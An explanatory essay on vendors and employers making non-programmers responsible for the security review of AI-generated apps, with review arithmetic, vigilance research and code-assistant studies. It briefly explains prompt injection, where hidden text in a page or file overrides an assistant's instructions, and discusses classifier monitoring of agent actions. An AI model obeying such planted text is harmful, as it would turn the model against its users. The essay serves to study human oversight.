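# Making non-experts responsible for the security review of AI outputs

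## What does it mean to make the user the security reviewer?

Companies that sell AI systems, and employers whose staff use them, commonly make the user responsible for checking an AI system's output before using it. When the output is software or an action on someone's computer, this includes a security review, which means looking for flaws that an attacker could exploit or that would expose data. Professional programmers have long done such reviews for one another. People who have never written a program are now responsible for them too, because AI systems let them build and publish software by describing it.

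Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI app builder for a customer portal where people can log in, look at past orders and change their delivery address. The owner makes a test account, places an order, sees it appear in the list and publishes the site. But the portal only checks that a visitor has logged in, not whether the order they ask for is theirs. The web address of each order page ends in a number, say 1041, and a customer who changes it to 1042 sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. Every screen the owner looked at was correct and would have looked the same if the portal had included the missing check.

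TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* describes a real case with a similar outcome. Lovable sells the kind of app builder the shop owner used. Security researcher Taimur Khan found 16 flaws, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable had showcased, and the app exposed more than 18,000 user records. Going by the headline, Lovable responded that users should take more care.

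### Flaws, attacks and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The shop portal has a kind called broken access control, in which the software fails to enforce who may see or change what.

Another fault, injection, arises when a program puts a visitor's text straight into a command. If the shop's search box pastes whatever a customer types into a database query, a customer can type query code instead of a product name. The database has no way to separate the customer's part of the query from the owner's, so it runs both and may return the full customer list.

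An exposed secret is a password or access key that outsiders can read. Apps use these keys to connect to payment providers, mailing services and databases. If a key is in the code that visitors' browsers download, anyone who opens the browser's source view can copy it.

In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, a colleague or a delivery firm to trick someone into sending a password or payment. Prompt injection is a related attack on AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as inserting malicious text to override an AI assistant's instructions. The text may be in a web page or file that the system reads during an ordinary task, so the user may never see it.

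Prompt injection matters more once the system can act. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, changes and runs code over many steps. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, checks and limits. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, coding agents in 2026 run commands on the machine, install packages, edit files, use the network and send code to shared repositories. The harness can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. OWASP warns that many developers turn on automatic acceptance, which gives the agent their full permissions with very little oversight.

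Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI system and accepting the code with little or no inspection. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026). That paper applies the term more broadly, to any development done mainly in natural language, including by professionals who inspect the code. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, 2026) reserves it for non-technical people who build applications quickly with generative AI.

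Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of agent autonomy, and the user reviews something different at each. With plain autocomplete, the user accepts or refuses each suggestion. With guided generation, the user decides whether to copy a fragment of code into the project. When an agent edits several files, the user approves a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. When an agent uses tools, the user reviews single commands or risky steps. With an autonomous agent, the user approves only the finished result. At the top level, people set the agent's policies and handle exceptions. The shop owner is at the fifth level, where the whole portal arrives at once, and may never open its code.

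Jha and colleagues think experienced developers may be able to inspect AI-generated code, but people with little programming knowledge may struggle to find its flaws. They cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them.

### What vendors and employers ask of the user

Current product documents explicitly make the user the security reviewer. Under the heading "User responsibility", Anthropic's *How we approach security* tells users of Claude Code, a coding agent, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." This applies to all users, whatever their skill. The sentence fits manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs commands. By the end of October 2026, however, Anthropic had made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS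 Code editor. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions "instead of you" and blocks those it judges unsafe. Anthropic kept the sentence about responsibility, so users in auto mode are still responsible for reviewing the actions the classifier allows, even though they aren't asked to review them.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, require users to evaluate output for "accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, with human review "as appropriate". The clause doesn't mention security but is broad enough to cover it, and users accept that they use the output at their "sole risk". OpenAI's *Business Terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating output. A business can assign that work to someone who knows how to do it, but an individual will usually have to do any human review themselves.

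GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant, makes users responsible for reviewing and validating each suggestion before they accept it. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot agents makes users "ultimately responsible" for the commands that the terminal version runs. Those products mostly serve programmers, but the agents card also covers Spark, which builds web applications without requiring the user to write code. GitHub offers Spark to designers and product managers as well as developers. It warns that Spark may introduce vulnerabilities and tells users to "always review and test the generated application thoroughly", but doesn't explain how users who can't write code should review it. GitHub acknowledges on the same card that people accept wrong output mainly because the mistakes "may be hard to detect".

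The shop owner would be in a similar position to a Lovable customer. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the user "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable provides the output "as is" and does not guarantee that the service will be secure. Its entry requirement is based on age rather than expertise, and users must be at least 18 or have a parent's permission. (OpenAI's minimum age is 13, or higher where a country requires it.) Lovable also forbids customers on standard terms from putting payment card numbers or government identifiers into the service. That would keep some of the most damaging data out of the portal if the owner has read the clause, but names, addresses and order histories could still go in.

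Replit, which runs a rival app builder, sets out the division of labour in most detail. Its responsibility table makes Replit responsible for generating code and "You" responsible for verifying that code's "correctness, security, and licensing", for access control in the published app, and for penetration testing, which means attacking one's own software to find its weak points. Replit watches published apps for known flaws in the outside components they use and alerts the owner, who then has to fix them. Under this table, the owner of the shop portal is responsible for the missing check.

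Employers ask for more. *AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026), which sets rules for Maryland's executive agencies, holds developers "100% responsible" for the final version of anything a coding assistant produces. They must check every suggestion for flaws such as SQL injection (the database attack described above) and weak cryptography, and must "fully understand" the code and be able to explain it before committing it. The UK Government's *AI Insights* (2025) likewise gives the programmer "sole responsibility" and tells developers to commit only changes they understand. Both policies add review by a colleague. *Security*, guidance from the British environment department, Defra, asks staff to look for common vulnerabilities and embedded keys and to run a scanning tool over the code. These rules are all written for people whose job is software, who can reasonably meet a requirement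 to understand the code.

### Why the duty falls to the user

One decent reason to make the user the security reviewer is that the user knows what the software is for. Only the shop owner can say whether the delivery driver should see customers' phone numbers, or whether two people in one household may share an account. Replit says customers are responsible for access control and penetration testing because these "depend on context only you have". That seems to me a good reason for the owner to state the rules, and Replit does tell customers to explain to its agent who should have access to what. It is a much weaker reason for the owner to verify that the code enforces those rules, since that also takes technical skill.

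The user is also present when the decision is made. Copilot's inline suggestions enter a file only when the user accepts them, as GitHub points out, and nobody else is watching at that moment. A specialist would have to review the code afterwards or delay every step.

A vendor that paid someone to read every app its customers generate would have to charge for it, and the shop owner might then have no portal at all. Leaving the review to the user costs the vendor nothing, and the contracts also leave the user with most of the loss from a bad review. Lovable caps its total liability, as far as the law allows, at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which is zero for someone on a free plan. OpenAI's cap is the same sum or $100, whichever is greater. How far these caps are enforceable depends on the law.

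Finally, a person has to be accountable for the result, because a model can't be. A named person also has a reason to care how the software turns out. Abiola and Maffeo rule out "AI did it" as an excuse for bugs or security incidents. GitHub records the person who started a task as co-author of the code its cloud agent writes, so that others can later trace the work to that person.

### Accountability, review and ability

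These reasons support different things, which policies tend to treat as one. Users who are accountable for an output must take the blame, pay for the damage or put it right if it causes harm. Users who are asked to review an output are told to look at it before it goes ahead. Users who are able to judge an output would notice a flaw if there were one.

In older trades, accountability, the task of review and the ability to judge can easily be divided between people. A restaurant owner is accountable for the safety of the wiring and hires an electrician to inspect it. People don't assume the building is safer because the owner has looked at the fuse box. With AI output, a contract can make the user accountable and a button on a screen can prompt them to review, but neither gives them the ability to judge. The competence gap is the difference between the skill a review needs and the skill the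 assigned reviewer has. A non-expert reviewer is someone asked to approve an output whose security flaws they could not reliably find without help. This depends on the output as much as on the person, so a good web designer may well be a non-expert reviewer of cryptographic code.

The *AI Coding Governance Framework* (2026), written for the staff of an American city, separates accountability for code from its security review and release. It covers "citizen developers", employees outside the IT department who build applications with AI. They are fully accountable for the code, must complete training and must validate everything the AI generates. But IT staff review all the code before launch, run the security scans and are the only people who may put it into production.

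| Source | Who answers for the output | Who looks at it | Skill required of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | User | User in manual mode, mostly a classifier in auto mode | None stated |
| OpenAI, individual terms | User | User | None stated |
| GitHub, Copilot agents | User | User, plus automated scanners for the cloud agent | None stated |
| Lovable | User | User | None stated |
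| Replit | User | User, plus Replit's alerts on outside components | None stated |
| Abiola and Maffeo, Maryland | Developer | Developer, a colleague and automated scans | Must understand and explain the code |
| UK Government | Programmer | Programmer and a colleague | Must understand the code |
| *AI Coding Governance Framework* | Citizen developer | Citizen developer, then IT staff | Required training |

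Even careful policy writers can confuse one of the three with another. Abiola and Maffeo rate tools that generate large blocks of code as limited risk, partly because a person deliberately copies and pastes the result. Pasting shows that a person was present, but not that they could have spotted an injection flaw. This does little harm in Maryland, where developers must also understand the code and get a colleague to approve it. An organization that adopted the same reasoning without those requirements would have no assurance that anyone could spot the flaw.

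Advice for non-technical users differs on how much ability they need. Product Talk's *How to Use Claude Code Safely*, a guide for people who don't program, tells readers never to let Claude do anything on their machine that they don't understand, which means "you have to understand everything it is doing". A beginner who followed that rule strictly would refuse much of what the agent proposes. The guide tells readers to stop and ask Claude for an explanation, so they judge the agent partly by its own account. freeCodeCamp's *How to Use Lovable Responsibly* requires much less: its readers need not be security experts, as long as they slow down enough to ask good questions. The shop owner could follow that advice in good faith and still publish the portal without asking what a logged-in customer sees after changing the number in the address.

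## When does a reviewer's lack of skill make the review worthless?

The shop owner's review of the customer portal was worthless as a security check because every screen would have looked the same without the flaw. Few reviewers are in that position with every output. A review by someone who misses many flaws can still be worth having, depending on how often they reject bad work, how often they reject good work, and how much bad work there is.

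The hit rate, h, is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The share of outputs that are flawed before review is p. The measure of skill is the gap between h and f rather than h alone, since a person who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100% without knowing anything about security.

### What an approval is worth

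Of all the outputs, a share p(1 − h) is flawed and gets past the reviewer, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is sound and gets past. So the chance that an approved output is flawed is:

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the reviewer rejects flawed outputs as often as sound ones, so that h = f. Then (1 − h) appears in every term and cancels, which leaves p. An approved output is as likely to be flawed as an unreviewed one, so the approval carries no information. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything and of one who flips a coin. The coin-flipper blocks half the flawed outputs, but also half the sound ones. If f is higher than h, an approved output is more likely to be flawed than an unreviewed one. This could happen if the reviewer distrusts long, fussy code and rejects code whose extra length comes from security checks.

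In an example with invented numbers, an AI system produces 1,000 changes to a program, and 100 of them are flawed. A weak reviewer has h = 0.15 and f = 0.05, and a better one has h = 0.70 and f = 0.10.

| | Weak reviewer | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes rejected | 15 | 70 |
| Sound changes rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Flawed changes approved | 85 | 30 |
| Sound changes approved | 855 | 810 |
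| Share of approved changes that are flawed | 9.0% | 3.6% |

Without any review, the chance of a flaw is 10%, so the weak reviewer's approval should hardly change anyone's confidence in the code. The share of code that is flawed before review, p, also matters. In the audit of vibe-coded applications that Jha and colleagues cite, it is about 0.9. With p at 0.9 and a reviewer who approves or rejects whole applications, an application approved by the weak reviewer still has an 89% chance of a flaw, and one approved by the better reviewer has a 75% chance.

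Measured pairs of h and f are easier to find for phishing than for code. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants who sorted emails into phishing and legitimate caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. If one email in ten were phishing, a review with those rates would be useful, because it would lower the chance that an accepted email is an attack from 10% to about 3%. But reviewers can see some of the evidence of phishing in the email itself, while they often can't see evidence of a security flaw by looking at a finished app.

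### When a review pays for itself

A review costs time, and every false alarm wastes sound work. Let L be the loss avoided by rejecting a flawed output, c the cost of reviewing one output, and a the cost of rejecting a sound one. The review is worth its cost when:

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × a

If a flaw in the same 1,000 changes costs $1,000 on average, a review $10 and a false alarm $200, the weak reviewer leaves the owner $4,000 worse off. Catching 15 flaws saves $15,000, but the reviews cost $10,000 and the 45 false alarms cost $9,000. The better reviewer saves $70,000 at a cost of $28,000, and would still save more than they cost at $40 a review.

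The weak reviewer's work is still worth doing if each flaw costs $1,500, because it then saves $22,500 for the same $19,000. It may still be a poor use of the money if a scanning tool or a specialist would catch more for the same price. A reviewer whose h equals f can also save more than the review costs, but only when flaws are so costly that the owner would do better to throw away every output unread.

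### How a weak review can do harm

The arithmetic so far holds only if people treat an approved output as they would have treated it without a review, and they often won't. Once the shop owner thinks the portal has been reviewed, they may invite more customers, store more data in it or skip a scan they had planned.

Let k be the factor by which the label "reviewed" raises exposure, meaning the harm a surviving flaw can do. Without a review, the expected loss per output is pL. With one, it is k × p(1 − h)L, if we ignore false alarms. The review therefore increases the expected loss when k is greater than 1/(1 − h). For the weak reviewer, that threshold is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so an 18% rise in exposure cancels the review's benefit. For the better reviewer, the threshold is about 3.3.

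If the owner would have opened an unreviewed portal to 100 customers but opens the reviewed one to 200, k is 2 and the expected loss is 1.7 times what it would have been with no review. Skipping a scan that would have caught half the remaining flaws has the same effect as doubling the number of customers. More customers also bring more sales, and an owner might knowingly accept a higher risk, but this owner thinks the risk went down.

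The usual size of k is hard to estimate, and it surely differs between a hobby project and a hospital. But when the hit rate is low, k doesn't have to be large. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Why reviewers can't just pass on what they don't understand

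A non-expert can send doubtful outputs to a specialist, but how well this works depends on whether the reviewer doubts the right ones. The same formula applies to escalation, with h as the share of flawed outputs that make the reviewer uneasy and f as the share of sound outputs that do. If flawed and sound code look equally strange to the reviewer, the specialist gets a random sample. If all code looks strange, the specialist gets everything and does the whole review.

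The worst flaws for a non-expert reviewer are the ones that cause no unease. The shop portal's code is shorter and easier to follow without the missing check, so even an owner who opened the file would see nothing to question. The owner's confidence then depends on how well the portal works, not on how secure it is.

*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on why people fall for online deception, describes an experiment in which 53 undergraduates' confidence in spotting phishing messages was also unrelated to how many they spotted. Telling them to "ask if you're unsure" would not have singled out the students who needed help. In a programming study cited by Ghanem (2026) in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

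A rule based on the subject of a change, such as sending everything that touches logins to a specialist, avoids some of this. The reviewer only has to recognize that a change concerns logins, not that anything is wrong with it.

### Why rare flaws get past skilled people too

A reviewer's hit rate tends to fall when there is little to find, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

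Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew they were in a study when they read the scans in the laboratory, but the paper points out that people should, if anything, try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

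How rare each kind of target is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a code reviewer who often finds exposed keys could be poor at noticing a kind of flaw that appears once a year.

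*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect with email attacks. Participants did simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails and sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The experiment was small. The security company Kaspersky reports that it had 33 participants, all students, and a participant at the 1% rate would have seen only about three attacks. The results are decent evidence that the effect extends to email, but they give only a weak estimate of its size.

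As automatic filters remove more attacks, the person behind them gets worse at catching the rest, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The same could happen to reviewers of AI-generated code as models improve. Suppose the flawed changes in our example fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000, and the better reviewer's hit rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40 (again, invented numbers). Only 6 flaws get through instead of 30, so the software is safer. But the reviewer now reads 1,000 changes to catch 4 flaws. If each flaw caught saves $1,000, the review saves $4,000 but costs $10,000, even before counting false alarms, so it is no longer worth paying for.

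People may miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Unlike a T, though, an access control flaw isn't easy to recognize once someone looks at it. A non-expert reviewer may therefore miss rare flaws through inattention, and may also miss common ones because they lack the skill to recognize them.

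### What an effective reviewer needs

Skill and attention both appear in the conditions that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose for anyone who oversees an AI system. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if four things are true:

- The person has causal power, so they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that isn't connected to anything doesn't count.
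- The person has epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that there is a risk and what would reduce it.
- The person has self-control, so they can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind on it.
- The person has fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

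The shop owner has causal power, because they can decide not to publish. They presumably have self-control. Their intentions are mostly fitting, since they don't want to expose their customers, but they also want the portal to go live. Sterz and colleagues describe this kind of role conflict in people who oversee a system they also use for their own work. The owner clearly lacks epistemic access.

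Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because they see a competent person as simply one who is likely to meet the other conditions and keep meeting them. They do say that someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if they can be at all. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the conditions don't set a minimum standard. The formula above can supply one for security review, because it gives the hit rate at which the review becomes worthwhile or stops doing harm.

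They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On that view, an owner who couldn't have known about the missing check isn't morally responsible for overlooking it, even if the terms of service make them liable.

In a security review, someone may be trying to defeat the reviewer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could target each of the same four conditions, for example by threatening the reviewer. A hit rate measured on honest mistakes may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch code or commands that an attacker has disguised as harmless.

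### Measuring skill with seeded faults

An organization can measure a reviewer's hit rate. Ghanem proposes measuring competence by the share of seeded faults, known flaws planted on purpose, that the reviewer catches without help. The organization should repeat the test from time to time, because people who rely on automation lose practice. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, but the radiology study shows that the method is workable. Evans and colleagues gave the planted scans fictitious names and kept the results out of the official records, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong.

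A software team would have to keep planted flaws out of the published product. It would also have to mix in sound outputs. Otherwise it would measure h but not f, and a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The team would need to plant a fair number of flaws to estimate h precisely. If a reviewer catches three out of 20, the estimated hit rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

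Planted flaws can also be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI system's own flaws by their miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio above 1 means the system tends to make mistakes where the reviewer doesn't look. This is quite likely when the reviewer reads the system's explanation before forming a view. If the better reviewer in our example misses 30% of planted flaws but 45% of the system's own, the ratio is 1.5, and 5.3% of approved changes are flawed instead of 3.6%.

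Planting too many flaws also cancels the prevalence effect during the test. Participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* were right 82.1% of the time overall, which implies that close to half of their emails were phishing. In a normal inbox, the same people would probably catch fewer than 74.7% of phishing emails. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their cases slowly, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

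Some organizations plant targets to keep people alert. Airport X-ray machines in many countries insert fictitious weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied this using letters on a screen. In one experiment, people searched for two rare letters, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be chance. So planting injection flaws might keep a reviewer alert to injection but do little to help them find access control flaws. Planting also isn't always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that it didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

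### Lack of skill and other reasons for a miss

A low catch rate doesn't show why the reviewer missed the flaws. Ghanem lists separate indicators for competence, time, information, vigilance and the authority to halt a system. Remedying a lack of one does nothing for the others. Repeating the test and changing one condition at a time is one way to find the cause.

| What the reviewer lacks | What a repeated test would show | What would help |
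|---|---|---|
| Skill | Catch rate stays low with ample time, full information and a warning that flaws are present | A more skilled reviewer, effective training, or a check that doesn't rely on the user |
| Time | Catch rate rises when the reviewer has longer | Fewer outputs per reviewer, or a later deadline |
| Attention | Catch rate rises when flaws are common | Fewer trivial reviews, breaks, planted flaws with feedback |
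| Information | Catch rate rises when the reviewer can see the code, the access rules or the effects of an action | Showing those things at the moment of decision |
| Authority | The reviewer reports the flaw and the output goes ahead anyway | The power to stop a release, tested in drills |

The radiologists' results are consistent with a lack of attention. All six laboratory readers found nearly half of the cancers that the clinic had missed, so colleagues in the same practice had the skill. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a lack of time. In its workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They already knew the subject, so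 a course on it wouldn't have helped.

A reviewer can have formal authority to overrule a system but lack it in practice. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report each time they overrule a system may stop doing so. Ghanem proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule the system with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a system known to make errors isn't reviewing it, but the comparison alone can't show whether they are bored, rushed, avoiding paperwork or unable to see the errors.

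The shop owner had as much time as they wanted, a strong interest in the result and full authority to delay the launch. Even with a longer review period or a stronger warning, they would have had almost no chance of noticing the missing check.

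## Can users of code assistants see the security flaws in the code they get?

Unlike the shop owner, most of the people researchers have studied can program. In a typical experiment, programmers write code with or without an AI assistant, and experts then look for vulnerabilities in the result. The finished code mixes flaws that the assistant introduced and the programmer missed with flaws that the programmer introduced unaided, so these experiments don't measure a hit rate. But in several studies, researchers also asked participants how secure they thought their code was, which gives some idea of whether they could see the flaws that remained.

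### Early experiments

The programming study that Ghanem cites is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). Its assistant ran on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022 that was far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people up to two hours to write several short programs, and analysed five of the programming tasks. The assistant was available to 33 people but not to the other 14, and everyone could search the internet. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. All the participants knew that the tasks concerned security and had shown that they could read a simple loop.

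| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a cryptographic key | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. In the database task, the assistant often wrote code open to injection. The group without the assistant was very small, though, and its 43% on the encryption task represents six people. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). This is fair evidence that this assistant did harm on tasks like these, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

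The participants' confidence is more relevant to whether they could have reviewed the code. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those whose encryption code was insecure rated its security 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it. People who trusted the assistant less tended to give better answers, and 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

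One participant checked the assistant's code carefully and still missed a flaw. The code, which was meant to sign messages, wouldn't run at first because a line that loads a library was missing. The participant worked this out from the error message, added the line, wrote tests to confirm that the code signed messages correctly, and submitted it once the tests passed. The code was still insecure, but the participant had tested only whether it worked, much as the shop owner had with the portal.

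*Lost at C* (2022) found a much milder result, as Gustavo Sandoval, who ran the experiment with colleagues, recounts in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026). They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted students introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. Copilot was already known to produce vulnerable code on its own, but Sandoval points out that people edit and reject suggestions, so many of a model's bugs never reach the final program.

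Sandoval's caveats suggest why his results differ from those of Perry and colleagues, though he doesn't discuss their study. C makes programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and small mistakes easily become vulnerabilities. Both groups of his students therefore made many errors, which could hide a difference between them. C was also the language of the one task on which Perry and colleagues found no harm. Sandoval thinks the result could reverse for server-side website code, where injection and login flaws dominate, and the database task in the other study was of that kind. Perry and colleagues add that *Lost at C* used a weaker model with fixed settings. The experiments also counted flaws differently and recruited different people, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

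Even a finding that code assistants add no harm would give little reassurance to someone relying on the programmer's review. Sandoval stresses that programmers with and without the assistant both wrote many bugs, and that the experiment compared the two groups with each other, not with a standard of safe code.

### Working developers in 2026

In March 2026, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues published *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, which reports a larger experiment with Google's Gemini. They hired 159 freelance developers, most of whom programmed for a living, to build part of a web application where people register, log in and keep a list of links. One group of 53 used no AI, another used the free version of Gemini and a third used the paid version. They told everyone to pay attention to security, then scored the 138 submissions that worked, giving a point for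 each of five common flaws that a submission avoided.

The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. No difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI was close to significant (p = 0.065), so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. There was no sign of the harm that Perry and colleagues found with the older model.

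Gemini seems to have helped with some flaws much more than with others. About 19% of submissions written with Gemini stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without AI. SQL injection was also about half as common with Gemini. But around 95% of submissions, with or without AI, were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. Only four developers reported doing anything to prevent this, and nobody listed it among their difficulties. An app with this flaw works normally, so a developer who has never heard of the attack has no reason to look for it.

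Developers in all three groups thought their solutions were fairly secure, rating them between 5.2 and 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, although the typical submission had about three of the five flaws. One developer using free Gemini admitted to trusting its code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

Programming experience improved security by a statistically significant amount, but Jost and colleagues give two different estimates of the effect. In their results table, about five more years of experience raise the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%, while their text gives 43%. Either way, the effect is modest. A developer who avoids 42% of the flaws would avoid roughly 47% to 51% with five more years of experience. Prior security experience, which could be as little as one course, made no statistically significant difference, and developers who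 had it scored slightly lower.

Two smaller studies from 2026 show even more clearly how much professionals miss. In one, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 44 professional developers each completed tasks with and without Copilot, using ready-made components for security functions. They knew the researchers would evaluate security. Nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition, and many didn't realize their final code was insecure. Asking Copilot specifically about security sometimes led to a safer version, but Copilot missed some kinds of mistakes.

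In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 software engineers use a Gemini coding agent for ordinary tasks such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. The task instructions didn't mention security, although the engineers had just been interviewed about it. At least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first request to the agent, and 12 finished without catching any security problem that the instructions hadn't pointed out.

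One of the two engineers who caught something was working on a page where people update their profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different user number. The engineer saw this immediately. The mistake is nearly the same as the one in the shop portal, and spotting it in the code takes some knowledge of how websites handle logins. The other engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one that the engineer admitted not having thought of.

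Two out of 14 is about 14%, close to the invented hit rate of the weak reviewer in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because the engineers chose different tasks, and Bappy and colleagues counted people who caught something, not the share of flaws caught. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%. Years of experience didn't predict who succeeded, but none of the engineers had more than five. Jost and colleagues studied many more people with a wider range of experience, so their finding that experience helps is more reliable.

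### What this implies for people who can't program

Everyone in the Gemini experiment had at least a year's experience of developing software, so the trend towards less secure code with less experience may not extend to complete beginners. A person who can't program will mostly hand in whatever the model writes, so the security of the result depends mainly on the model. That code might even be more secure than a professional's. In the experiment, the subgroup with the best average score, 2.68, was 19 developers with no security experience who used paid Gemini.

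If a beginner's app turned out to be secure, it would be because the model wrote secure code, not because the beginner reviewed it. The studies give little reason to expect the review to help, since many developers who could read the code and knew that security mattered still missed its flaws.

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders about how they check code. The sample had 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code is useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems.

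Professionals and non-developers differed in their ability to deal with flaws in AI-generated code. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of debugging the code themselves. They tended to agree that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code, while professionals tended to disagree.

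Experience seems to matter here because it brings practice. When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people used AI tools and how many hours a week they coded without them, which group people belonged to no longer predicted how they checked code. People who coded more without AI checked more often. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, so they weren't getting this practice.

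These are all self-reports, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. All three groups tended to agree that they test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it, and that they usually run it once to see if it works. For a non-developer, "carefully" may mean trying every button, as the shop owner did. The survey questions covered only flaws in general, and someone can believe that AI-generated code is often fragile without knowing that a customer might be able to read another customer's orders.

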